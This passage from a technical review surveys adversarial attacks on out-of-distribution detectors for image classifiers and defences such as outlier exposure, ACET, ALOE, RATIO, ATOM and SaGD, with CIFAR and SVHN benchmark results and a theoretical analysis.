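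On house numbers and traffic signs, OE does offer some protection. Under the same attacks, maximum-softmax detection trained without outliers had an FPR of 99.89% on SVHN and 97.59% on traffic signs, compared with 69.36% and 25.85% for OE. Digits and road signs have standardised shapes, so they may be easier than photographs of cats and trucks to separate from other images by a wide margin.

The protection is uneven, though, and the results on unaltered images did not show this. Before the attack, the SVHN detector accepted only 0.02% of one set of scene photographs and 0.48% of CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, it accepted 41.86% of the scenes and 95.49% of the CIFAR-10 images.

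The protection on traffic signs also doesn't last as the budget grows. At 2/255, Chen and colleagues measured an FPR of 96.79%, but the AUROC was still 83.06%, and the best threshold would have misjudged only 16.09% of an equal mix of attacked signs and attacked OOD images. An inlier attack can force the threshold low enough to produce that FPR by ruining the scores of just over 5% of the signs. Someone willing to reject more signs would have a usable detector at this budget, though not a good one.

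Other ways of using the outliers were no more robust on CIFAR-10. In the *ATOM* tests by Chen and colleagues, a network with five extra classes for rejected inputs had an FPR of 2.78% before the attack, the lowest of any existing method, and 99.98% under it.

### Detectors that do not train on real outliers

Detectors can have this weakness without outlier training. Sehwag and colleagues had already found it in 2019 in ODIN, which needs no retraining. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly alters each input to raise the classifier's confidence, which tends to rise more for in-distribution inputs. Before any attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of the inputs from every OOD dataset they tried. They then ran 100 steps of PGD towards a random class. At 8/255, ODIN accepted 68.8% of attacked ImageNet photographs and 81.6% of attacked photographs from the internet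 as in-distribution. At 16/255, it accepted between 97.4% and 99.8% of the inputs from every dataset except Gaussian noise.

Only 4.2% of the noise images got past the detector, but nearly all of them did when Sehwag and colleagues repeated the test with a different network architecture.

Their second detector had learned to give low confidence to artificial outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce new images. It accepted at most 47.5% of the attacked inputs when changes were limited to 16/255, and still well under 100% when they removed the limit. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the image with a real CIFAR-10 picture, which this detector accepts 95% of the time, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients were too uninformative to guide the search. The 47.5%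 is therefore better read as a minimum for the attack success rate than as a measure of robustness.

Attacks aimed only at the classifier can also defeat detectors applied after training. On ImageNet, 12 of the 16 detectors that Lorenz and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 5.2% or less against PGD with a budget of 4/255. These detectors scored the misclassified images as more in-distribution than ordinary ones.

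Whether maximum-softmax detection misses an adversarial image seems to depend on how far the attack goes past the class boundary. PGD keeps changing the image after the label has changed, so the wrong class ends up with a very high score. DeepFool, another attack in the same tests, looks for the smallest change that alters the label and then stops. At that point two classes are nearly tied, so confidence is low. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 99.3% of the PGD images and 39.8% of the DeepFool images, although both attacks fooled the classifier almost every time.

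The two Mahalanobis detectors stood out against PGD on ImageNet, but their AUROCs against DeepFool were only 65.1% and 49.2%. Their success against PGD is also weak evidence of robustness, because that attack was not designed to keep the features close to a class average. An attacker can do this by including the distance in the loss, as Chen and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 for the same kind of score.

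### Large pretrained models

Large models trained on huge image collections detect near-OOD inputs far better than the small networks in most of these tests. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) examines whether they also resist attack. The main model was a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs, its best AUROC was 97.98%, above a human benchmark of about 96%.

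Fort attacked 128 of the CIFAR-10 images with 30 small signed steps and left the CIFAR-100 images alone. These are the AUROCs at a budget of 1/255:

| Detector | Unperturbed | Under outlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, maximum softmax | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Transformer, relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP, class names only | 94.68% | below 10% |

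CLIP is a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To use it as a detector, Fort scored each image against the names of the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 classes, then subtracted the highest CIFAR-10 score from the highest CIFAR-100 score. The detector needs no training on either dataset. But an attacker can succeed by raising the score for any one of the 100 CIFAR-100 names, and CLIP was the least robust of the four.

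The relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust to attack. It takes an image's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole, so an attacker gains less by moving the features towards the centre of all the data. Averaging the scores of two different networks also improved robustness. In a separate test at a lower input resolution, the relative distance had an AUROC under attack of 69.82% and 68.53% with the two networks alone, and 78.64% with their scores averaged.

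On house numbers, the relative distance lost most of its advantage. Its AUROC fell from 97.19% to 43.22%, while the plain distance's fell from 99.40% to 34.47%. Both ended lower on these far-OOD inputs than on the near-OOD CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same pattern for an OE detector.

The attack's strength also depends heavily on the resolution at which the attacker changes the image. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32-by-32 CIFAR images. For the results above, Fort changed the enlarged images, which have 442,368 values instead of 3,072. When Fort changed the small images before enlarging them, the same budget lowered the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance only from 97.98% to 93.11%.

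The linear illustration helps explain this, because in it the rise in a score is the budget multiplied by the sum of the absolute gradients. Changing one pixel of the small image changes a whole block of pixels in the enlarged one, so gradients of opposite sign within the block cancel. An attacker who changes the enlarged image directly can choose the sign of each pixel's change and so achieve the full sum. A budget of 1/255 is therefore a much greater threat to a system that accepts large photographs than to one that accepts only thumbnails, and results at different resolutions are not comparable.

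### Attacks that go beyond small pixel changes

An attacker doesn't have to limit the change to each pixel, although such a limit is convenient for gradient methods. *ATOM* tested an attack that applied 15 ordinary kinds of image corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five levels of severity, and kept whichever of the 75 versions the detector scored as most in-distribution. This attack needs only the detector's scores, not its parameters.

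Under attack, the FPR of the OE detector rose from 0.60% to 23.44% on SVHN, from 3.66% to 56.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.21% to 99.96% on CIFAR-100. When the CIFAR-10 detector was shown SVHN images, its FPR rose from 1.55% to 75.62%.

These rates describe an attacker who can try 75 corrupted versions of each image, whereas a camera in fog produces only one version. If each version had an independent 1% chance of acceptance, at least one of the 75 would be accepted 53% of the time. The corruptions of a single image are far from independent, so this calculation doesn't estimate the detector's error on a typical damaged image, but it shows that a high worst-of-75 rate can occur with a low average rate.

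Chen and colleagues also combined the two attacks by choosing the worst corruption and then adding a PGD perturbation of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10 the FPR was 99.99%, little higher than under PGD alone, which already succeeded almost every time. On SVHN the combined attack raised the FPR to 99.65%, compared with 69.36% for PGD alone and 23.44% for corruption alone. Even a detector trained to resist PGD perturbations accepted 96.33% of inputs on SVHN under the combined attack, compared with only 7.02% under PGD alone.

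Attackers can also confine a large change to a small area. Lorenz and colleagues used PGD to alter an 8-by-8 patch of each CIFAR-10 image, with no limit on the pixel values. The patches are plainly visible, yet the 16 detectors missed between 76% and 98% of the images.

These attacks can also work on physical objects. Sehwag and colleagues designed and printed custom signs that are not real traffic signs. They allowed any change within a chosen region and accounted for different lighting, angles and sizes. A traffic-sign system assigned the signs to the class the attackers intended in 95.2% of cases. In another test, they attacked a commercial content-moderation service without access to its parameters. They estimated the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the returned probabilities changed. The service then placed harmless images, including digits and clothing,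 in categories such as "explicit" and "drugs", with an average confidence of 70%. The attack took about 3,000 queries on average.

The attacks so far all damage an existing picture or add something to it. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) instead search for plausible new OOD inputs. They describe each candidate by a short list of numbers, z, which a generator g turns into an image. In one version, z holds settings such as rotation, shift and scale for an existing picture, and in another it holds brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In the most flexible version, g is StyleGAN2, a GAN that they trained on the OOD test set, and z is a point on a sphere in 64 dimensions.

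The aim is to find the z whose image the detector considers least foreign. Going straight downhill tends to end in the nearest dip, so Yoon and colleagues draw samples with a probability proportional to

exp(−f(g(z)) / T)

where f is the detector's score, higher for less familiar images, and T is a temperature. The sampler proposes a random move and always accepts it if the score falls. If the score rises, it accepts the move with a probability that shrinks as the rise grows. With T = 0.1, for example, it would accept a rise of 0.2 about 14% of the time. These occasional steps uphill let the search leave one dip and find a deeper one. The best image found along the way becomes the attack. Like the corruption attack, this search needs only the detector's scores.

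For detectors trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, Yoon and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| OOD inputs | OE | ATOM | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Small pixel changes | 56.6% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Rotation, shift and scale | 75.1% | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| Colour changes | 95.3% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| StyleGAN2 images | 62.0% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The three detectors performed too similarly on unaltered images to rank them. CSI, which learns its features without labels and uses no outliers, was the best of the 14 detectors on generated house numbers, but its AUROC on generated faces was only 48.4%, compared with 73.6% for OE. ATOM, which trains on attacked outliers, withstood small pixel changes almost perfectly but did no better than OE on generated house numbers.

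## Training the detector on attacked outliers

Outlier exposure (OE) lowers a network's confidence on each training outlier but doesn't constrain its confidence on nearby images, so an attacker can raise the confidence by slightly perturbing an outlier. The direct remedy is to attack the outliers during training, so that the network also learns low confidence on their perturbed versions.

### A maximum inside a minimum

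This kind of training solves two nested problems. For outliers x′, it looks for the network weights that minimise

E[max over δ of H(U; p(x′ + δ))]

where δ ranges over the perturbations within the budget and H(U; p) is the OE loss. The inner problem keeps the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer problem changes the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed image. In practice, each training step goes as follows:

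1. Take a batch of outliers and run a few steps of PGD on each to raise its loss.
2. Update the weights on the perturbed copies, as OE would on ordinary outliers.
3. Discard the copies, because a different perturbation may be the worst one for the updated network.

If the inner search always found the perturbation with the highest loss, a low loss would guarantee robustness around the training outliers. With ten classes, any image with a confidence of 50% or more has an OE loss of at least 2.67, so a maximum loss below 2.67 would mean that confidence stays under 50% for every allowed perturbation. But PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low training loss could also mean that the search has failed.

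### Attacking noise images

Hein and colleagues applied this idea to OOD detection in 2018 with adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Its loss is

E[−log p_y(x)] + λ·E[max over δ of log(confidence at z + δ)]

The first term uses unaltered in-distribution images, and the second uses noise images z. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and half were uniform random noise. A blur then smoothed both kinds. Noise images made up half of each batch, and the attack took 40 steps within a budget of 0.3.

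To isolate the effect of training on attacked noise, Hein and colleagues also trained networks on the same noise without perturbing it. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with and without attacks both gave unaltered noise an average confidence of 10%, the lowest possible. Under a 200-step attack, the network trained without attacks had an average confidence of 98.5% and an AUROC of 3.2%, while ACET had an average confidence of 11.2% and an AUROC of 99.9%. Training on attacked noise made much less difference on MNIST, where the network trained on plain noise already had an AUROC of 99.8% under attack.

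These results are weak evidence about photographs, because the only OOD inputs that Hein and colleagues attacked were noise of the kind used in training. Training on noise also did not help the CIFAR-10 network detect near-OOD inputs. On unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs, its AUROC was 85.2% with ACET and 85.6% with ordinary training.

One advantage of using noise as an outlier is that even a perturbation budget of 0.3 will almost never turn it into a picture of a cat. A photograph of another animal is closer to a cat, so a large perturbation might give it real cat features. Training would then push the network towards low confidence on an image it should recognise.

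### Attacking both kinds of image

ALOE, the method that Chen and colleagues designed for two-sided attacks, uses web photographs as outliers and perturbs the in-distribution images too. Its loss is

E[max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ)] + λ·E[max over δ′ of H(U; p(x′ + δ′))]

The first term uses attacks on the class label, although an inlier attack at test time targets the confidence. Training with this term still gives some protection, because the confidence is never lower than the probability of the correct class. If that probability stays above 80% for every perturbation within the budget, no inlier attack can lower the confidence below 80%.

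Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and used 64 in-distribution images and 128 outliers in each batch. At a budget of 1/255, the training attack took only two steps, compared with ten for the test attack. They also trained networks with parts of the method removed, with these AUROCs averaged over six OOD test sets:

| Training | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, both attacked | CIFAR-100, unperturbed | CIFAR-100, both attacked |
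|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 98.5% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
| Attacked in-distribution images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| Attacked in-distribution images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |

A network trained on attacked in-distribution images and no outliers achieves much of the improvement over OE. Adding unaltered outliers mainly restores detection of ordinary OOD inputs, and attacking those outliers improves detection under attack by another 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on attacked outliers and unaltered in-distribution images, so it doesn't show how much attacking only the outliers would help.

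The detector would also perform worse in use than an AUROC of 91.3% suggests. At a 95% TPR, ALOE still accepted 54.0% of attacked OOD inputs on CIFAR-10 and 92.0% on CIFAR-100. On traffic signs it accepted 0.66%, compared with 25.85% for OE.

### Giving the two sides different budgets

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced RATIO, which uses nearly the same loss as ALOE. Unlike ALOE, RATIO allows larger perturbations to outliers than to in-distribution images, and it limits their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On a CIFAR image, an L2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change every value by about 4.6 brightness levels, or a single value from 0 to 255. Changing every value by one level gives a norm of about 0.22.

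Augustin and colleagues trained with a radius of 1 for outliers and either 0.25 or 0.5 for in-distribution images. They also adapted ACET to use web photographs and the OE loss. Their test attacked only the OOD inputs, within a radius of 1, using 100 steps and five random restarts. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training (in-distribution radius) | Classification accuracy | AUROC, unperturbed | AUROC, under outlier attack |
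|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| OE | 96.4% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| In-distribution attacks only (0.25) | 94.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| In-distribution attacks only (0.5) | 90.8% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| ACET, outlier attacks only | 94.1% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| RATIO (0.5) | 91.1% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

ACET, which attacks only the outliers during training, is the case missing from the ALOE comparison. When only outliers are attacked at test time, training on attacked outliers gives most of the benefit, and training on attacked in-distribution images as well adds little.

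RATIO's small lead over ACET on CIFAR-10 is also hard to interpret, because ACET used a smaller network. With RATIO's larger network, ACET's training attack seemed to stop working partway through, and Augustin and colleagues could not get a robust detector. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed even with the smaller network. RATIO did not have these problems, so attacking the in-distribution images may be worthwhile if only because it stabilises training. On SVHN, where both methods used the same network, the AUROC under attack was 97.5% for RATIO and 96.0% for ACET.

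A larger outlier radius is not always better. When Augustin and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 and SVHN images to raise a robust network's confidence in a chosen class, recognisable features of that class appeared at a radius of 1. They question whether a classifier should withstand changes larger than this, and the same doubt applies to perturbed outliers.

### Why the two margins can compete

Attacking images during training pushes the detection boundary away from them, whether they are in-distribution images or outliers. Where the two kinds of image lie close together, widening the margin between one kind and the boundary narrows the margin for the other.

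Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, illustrate this with points in a plane. A small network learns to separate in-distribution points from outliers, which lie on only some sides of them. The network also sees random points, standing in for generated outliers, which change with every pass through the data. The perturbation budget is 1. They compared the boundaries that resulted from attacking different sets of points:

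- **In-distribution points.** The boundary moved outwards and left a wide margin around them, except on the side facing the outliers, where the margin was narrower.
- **Outliers.** The boundary tightened around the in-distribution points on the side facing the outliers. This made the outliers slightly more robust and could make the in-distribution points less so.
- **Both.** The margin around the in-distribution points grew mainly in directions where there were no outliers.

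As in the single-pixel example, one of the attacks must succeed where the two budgets overlap. Suppose that training meets the same image equally often as a perturbed cat photograph and as a perturbed outlier. The first term of the ALOE loss calls for 100% "cat" there, and the second calls for equal probabilities. Together they are

−log p_cat + λ·H(U; p)

which is lowest when

p_cat = (1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

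and the other classes share the rest equally. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the confidence settles at 70%. With λ = 1 it is 55%, and with λ = 2 it is 40%. If the threshold is 60%, the detector accepts the image in the first case and rejects it in the other two. The weight λ therefore decides which attack succeeds. Azizmalayeri and colleagues likewise warn that the weight on attacked outliers needs careful selection.

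The RATIO results suggest that the two goals help each other when there is enough room. ACET never attacks in-distribution images in training, yet its CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 52.3% of them correctly under an attack of radius 0.5, compared with 0.0% for OE. Adding attacked outliers to training with in-distribution attacks of radius 0.25 raised accuracy under the same radius-0.5 attack from 65.0% to 70.5%. Augustin and colleagues explain that both parts of the loss train the network to keep its output constant under small changes. The outliers also provide more images for learning this, which reduces overfitting.

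Doubling RATIO's in-distribution radius from 0.25 to 0.5 also made little difference to robustness against outlier attacks. The AUROC under attack fell from 84.3% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10, rose from 54.5% to 55.5% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 97.5% on SVHN. If there were a strong trade-off between the margins at these budgets, all three should have fallen.

Larger perturbation budgets leave less room for margins around both in-distribution inputs and outliers. With both attacked on CIFAR-10, ALOE's AUROC was 83.3% at a budget of 2/255 and 75.5% at 4/255, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues later measured a value below chance at 8/255. The decline doesn't prove that the margins compete, because a larger budget also makes each attack stronger.

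### What the training costs

Most of the extra computation comes from the inner search, because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With two steps per image, ALOE needs about three times as many passes as OE. The formula Chen and colleagues used to set the number of steps gives nine steps at a budget of 8/255, which means ten times as many passes as OE. ACET takes 40 steps, but only on the noise half of each batch, so it needs about 21 times as many passes as the same training without the attack.

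Azizmalayeri and colleagues developed ATD, which trains a detector on top of an already robust network. They report that on a single consumer graphics card, the detector took five hours to train and the network about nine.

ALOE is slightly worse than OE at detecting unperturbed OOD inputs on CIFAR-10, and the gap is larger on CIFAR-100. ALOE's FPR on these inputs was 5.5% on CIFAR-10 and 62.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.5% and 56.5% for OE.

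Classification accuracy follows the same pattern. ALOE lowered it from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. RATIO, with an in-distribution radius of 0.25, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 81.5% to 74.4%. Both methods also make the classifier itself more robust. Under a label attack at 1/255, ALOE's CIFAR-100 classifier was 56.0% accurate, compared with 7.3% after ordinary training. This tradeoff may be acceptable if attacks are expected, but it is a poor one for a system that will receive only ordinary unfamiliar inputs.

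### Two methods from 2025

Adversarial Outlier Exposure replaces the long inner search with a single step. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, shorten its name to AOE, but it is unrelated to the AOE of Wan and colleagues. The method perturbs outliers to lower their energy, a score computed from the logits z₁, …, z_K:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

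Familiar inputs tend to have low energy. The "cat" picture with logits of 6, 3 and eight zeros has an energy of −6.07, while a picture with ten zero logits has an energy of −2.30. Training moves each outlier by

x̂ = x − ε·sign(gradient of E at x)

and then applies the OE loss to x̂. This loss doesn't control the energy directly. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the class probabilities, and so the loss, unchanged.

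Botschen and colleagues generated about 10,000 outliers with a GAN trained only on in-distribution images, and fine-tuned existing classifiers for ten passes over the data with ε = 0.5. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a step of that size is about 16 times the usual 8/255. As a control, they also trained with random noise added to the outliers. Averaged over eight OOD test sets, the energy detector had these results on unperturbed inputs:

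| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9% | 43.7% | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| OE | 93.8% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 42.4% |
| OE with random noise | 96.6% | 16.3% | 91.1% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial Outlier Exposure | 96.8% | 16.0% | 93.7% | 24.7% |

Random noise accounts for most of the gain over OE, and nearly all of it on CIFAR-10. The gradient adds some further gain on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100.

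The evidence for robustness is much weaker, because the test was too easy to pass. Botschen and colleagues perturbed only the OOD inputs, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one signed step. The attack also raised the OE loss instead of directly lowering the energy that the detector uses. The new method's AUROC stayed above 50% at every budget up to 1, but ordinary OE also stayed above 50% on every test set until the budget exceeded 0.75. In contrast, the attack by Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced an OE detector's AUROC to 3.7% with a budget of 0.01.

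Botschen and colleagues also perturbed in-distribution images, which made performance significantly worse. ALOE and RATIO benefited from perturbing in-distribution images, but their perturbations were far smaller, so competition between the margins may explain the difference. Training with PGD also gave worse detection than training with the single-step attack.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* presents SaGD, a method that trains without outliers. SaGD perturbs only in-distribution images, using a label attack called Jitter that rescales the logits and adds random noise to the attack's objective. The network learns to group images by class in two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic. The detector then scores an input by the distance between its features and those of its k-th nearest training image.

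Attacked training images can make the loss change sharply with small changes in the weights, which makes the network hard to train. SaGD therefore shifts the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss, but each update requires a second gradient computation.

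The tests covered five attacks with a budget of 8/255: PGD, Jitter, FGSM, FAB and Carlini–Wagner. FAB and Carlini–Wagner look for small changes that alter the label. The results are averages over six OOD test sets:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, FPR | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.46% | 95.77% | 50.89% | 87.26% |
| PGD | 28.69% | 94.70% | 48.31% | 88.13% |
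| Jitter | 26.43% | 95.05% | 47.63% | 88.15% |
| FAB | 28.99% | 94.68% | 49.08% | 87.88% |
| FGSM | 37.19% | 92.99% | 52.51% | 86.78% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 22.32% | 95.80% | 50.81% | 87.32% |

SaGD's FPR averaged 27.7% over all six conditions on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.6% for ATD and 56.1% for ATOM, which both train on attacked outliers. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, raised SaGD's FPR only to 32.2%.

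But on CIFAR-100, four of the five attacks made detection slightly better than no attack. An attacker can leave an image unchanged whenever a change would not help, so a competent attack on the detector should never improve detection. All five are standard attacks on the class label, while the detector depends on distances between features. A more relevant test would move an OOD image's features towards those of the nearest training images, much as Chen and colleagues did with the Mahalanobis distance.

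Most of SaGD's measured robustness comes from attacking the training images. Average FPR on CIFAR-10 was 73.4% without the Jitter attack, compared with 32.4% without the sharpness-aware updates. The choice of training attack also matters, since replacing Jitter with PGD lowered the AUROC on unperturbed inputs from 95.8% to 60.3%, not far above chance.

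## Choosing or generating outliers near the boundary

The benefit of training on attacked outliers depends on which outliers are used. Few photographs in a large web collection could be mistaken for CIFAR images, and a detector soon learns to reject nearly all the rest. Researchers have tried both selecting the difficult images and generating new ones.

### Why most random outliers teach little

ATOM, which Chen and colleagues designed to resist outlier attacks, gives the network an extra class for outliers. The loss on an outlier is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. An outlier with p = 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so one uncertain outlier adds as much to the loss as 69 easy ones.

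Chen and colleagues trained a network of this kind on CIFAR-10 with random outliers and scored 400,000 images from the outlier pool every ten epochs. Most scores were soon close to 1, and the proportion grew as training continued. Once most scores are this high, most unaltered outliers in a batch barely change the weights.

An attack can make an easy outlier difficult again. The network may reject a photograph with p = 0.99 but accept a perturbed copy of it. Easy outliers are therefore more useful in adversarial training than one would expect from their unperturbed scores.

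### How ATOM selects its outliers

Chen and colleagues drew their outliers from the 79 million pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images. Before each pass through the CIFAR training data, ATOM does the following:

1. Draw N = 400,000 candidates at random from the pool.
2. Run each one, unaltered, through the current network and record its extra-class probability.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest probability to the highest, so that the hardest come first.
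4. Skip the first qN candidates and keep the next n = 100,000.
5. Train on these outliers and the in-distribution images for one pass, then start again with new candidates.

With q = 0, the network trains on the hardest quarter of the candidates. With q = 0.125, it skips the hardest 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000. The largest possible value, 0.75, leaves only the easiest quarter.

ATOM trains with the same kind of min-max loss as the methods above. PGD perturbs half of the outliers in each batch, with five steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and the other half stay unaltered. ATOM doesn't attack in-distribution images, which may be why it doesn't reduce classification accuracy (95.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.4% after ordinary training). Scoring the candidates takes only forward passes, so selection needs much less compute than the attack. Training took 21 hours, compared with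 17 for ACET and 5 for OE.

### In-distribution images in the outlier pool

Some of the images ranked as the hardest outliers are actually in-distribution. Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR classes, and a good detector gives these a low outlier probability, so sorting by difficulty puts them first.

If 1% of the pool shows CIFAR-10 classes, a random choice of 100,000 outliers would include about 1,000 such pictures. A set of 400,000 candidates would include about 4,000, and with q = 0 the network might train on all of them. Skipping the first 50,000 candidates could remove all 4,000.

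Chen and colleagues tested five values of q. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR under outlier attacks with a budget of 8/255, averaged over six OOD test sets.

| q | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hardest quarter) | 7.0% | 36.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.125 | 39.6% | 20.6% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 52.4% | 24.9% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 38.7% |
| 0.75 (easiest quarter) | 66.2% | 21.9% | 62.7% |

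The SVHN results fit the idea behind ATOM well. Chen and colleagues treat the pool as free of SVHN data, so the hardest outliers are real outliers, and each step towards easier ones makes the detector worse. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes for the pool to overlap with, choosing either the hardest or the easiest outliers gives poor results.

The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10, where the easiest quarter gave an FPR of 21.9%, almost as good as the best setting and far better than the 44.3% from outliers chosen at random. So avoiding the hardest candidates seems to matter more for robustness there than finding difficult ones. Difficulty did help on unperturbed OOD inputs, where the FPR was 1.7% at q = 0.125 and 5.4% at q = 0.75. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points may be noise.

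They chose q without using the OOD test sets, taking the value with the lowest average FPR over unperturbed, corrupted and attacked versions of 10,000 held-out pictures from Tiny Images. This gave 0 for SVHN, 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. But the held-out pictures can show CIFAR classes, and correctly accepting one of these counts as an error.

A cleaner pool removes much of the need for q. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with random crops from small ImageNet pictures, which rarely contain a whole object. With these outliers, q = 0 was best on all three datasets. These are the FPRs under the same attack:

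| Method | Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACET (random choice) | Tiny Images | 74.5% | 76.3% |
| ACET (random choice) | ImageNet crops | 17.1% | 26.2% |
| ATOM (selected) | Tiny Images | 20.6% | 38.7% |
| ATOM (selected) | ImageNet crops | 7.5% | 18.3% |

Random crops from ImageNet, the cleaner pool, gave a more robust detector than selected pictures from Tiny Images. Anyone building a detector should probably look for a better collection before tuning the selection method. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, though, because the test sets include textures and cropped scenes, which ImageNet crops may resemble more closely.

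### What selection and attack training each contribute

Chen and colleagues tested the two parts of ATOM separately by training one network on randomly chosen outliers altered by an attack, and another on selected outliers left unaltered. The corruption column uses the worst-of-75 corruption attack.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD |
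|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, attacked | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 70.3% |
| Selected, unaltered | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Selected, attacked | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.7% |

Selecting outliers does not by itself protect a detector against PGD attacks, however close the outliers are to the in-distribution data. Selection helped more than adversarial training did against corruptions, which ATOM does not include in training.

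The 20.6% average also combines very different results. Two test sets use the same 10,000 scene photographs, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels in one and shrunk to that size in the other. Under attack, ATOM accepted 0.4% of the cropped versions and 52.8% of the shrunken ones.

ATOM's lead over ACET also depends on the network architecture. With DenseNet, which was used for the figures above, ATOM's FPR on CIFAR-10 was 54 percentage points lower than ACET's. With a WideResNet, it was 6.5 points lower (33.7% versus 40.2%). On CIFAR-100, the lead was large with both architectures.

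### ATOM's theorem

Chen and colleagues also analyse a simplified problem in which in-distribution inputs are points in d dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in every direction. When d is large, nearly all such points lie at a distance of about σ√d from μ. The detector accepts everything within a distance r of some centre u. The OOD inputs can have any distribution that places at most a small share ε_τ of them within a distance

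τ = σ√d + σγ + ε√d

of μ. Here γ sets the size of the margin, and ε√d is the furthest that an attacker with a budget of ε per coordinate can move a point.

A ball around μ with radius σ√d + σγ solves this problem. It rejects at most a fraction exp(−cγ²) of in-distribution inputs, where c is a constant, and accepts at most a fraction ε_τ of attacked OOD inputs. But μ is unknown, and the detector needs a centre within roughly σγ of it. The average of n in-distribution points is typically about σ√(d/n) from μ, so estimating μ this closely from in-distribution points alone takes about d/γ² of them.

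Outliers can reduce that number if they surround the in-distribution data. If they lie on a sphere around μ with radius σₒ√d, just outside the in-distribution points, a badly placed centre will be too close to some of them. The learner can therefore start from the average and search nearby for a centre that is far enough from the perturbed outliers.

A realistic pool contains only a small share ν of such informative outliers. In the model, another share ν comes from the in-distribution, and the rest comes from a very wide Gaussian with spread σ_q. The learner therefore keeps only outliers whose distance from the average lies between a and b. Like q, the lower limit excludes in-distribution points, while the upper limit removes easy outliers.

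Proposition 1 holds under three conditions, where C is a sufficiently large constant:

- σ²γ² ≥ C·ε·σₒ·d
- σ√d + C·σγ² < σₒ√d < C·σ√d
- σ_q√d > 2(σₒ√d + ‖μ‖)

It also requires n in-distribution points and n′ outliers, with

n ≥ (C·d/γ⁴)·log(1/α)

n′ ≥ (exp(C·γ⁴)/(ν²η²))·log(dσ/α)

where η measures how evenly the informative outliers cover their sphere. Then, for suitable limits and search settings, the learned detector achieves the same two error bounds as the ideal ball, with probability at least 1 − α.

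The number of in-distribution points falls from about d/γ² to d/γ⁴. In Chen and colleagues' example, where γ = d^(1/8), it falls from about d^(3/4) to √d. For a CIFAR image, with d = 3,072, it falls from roughly 413 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

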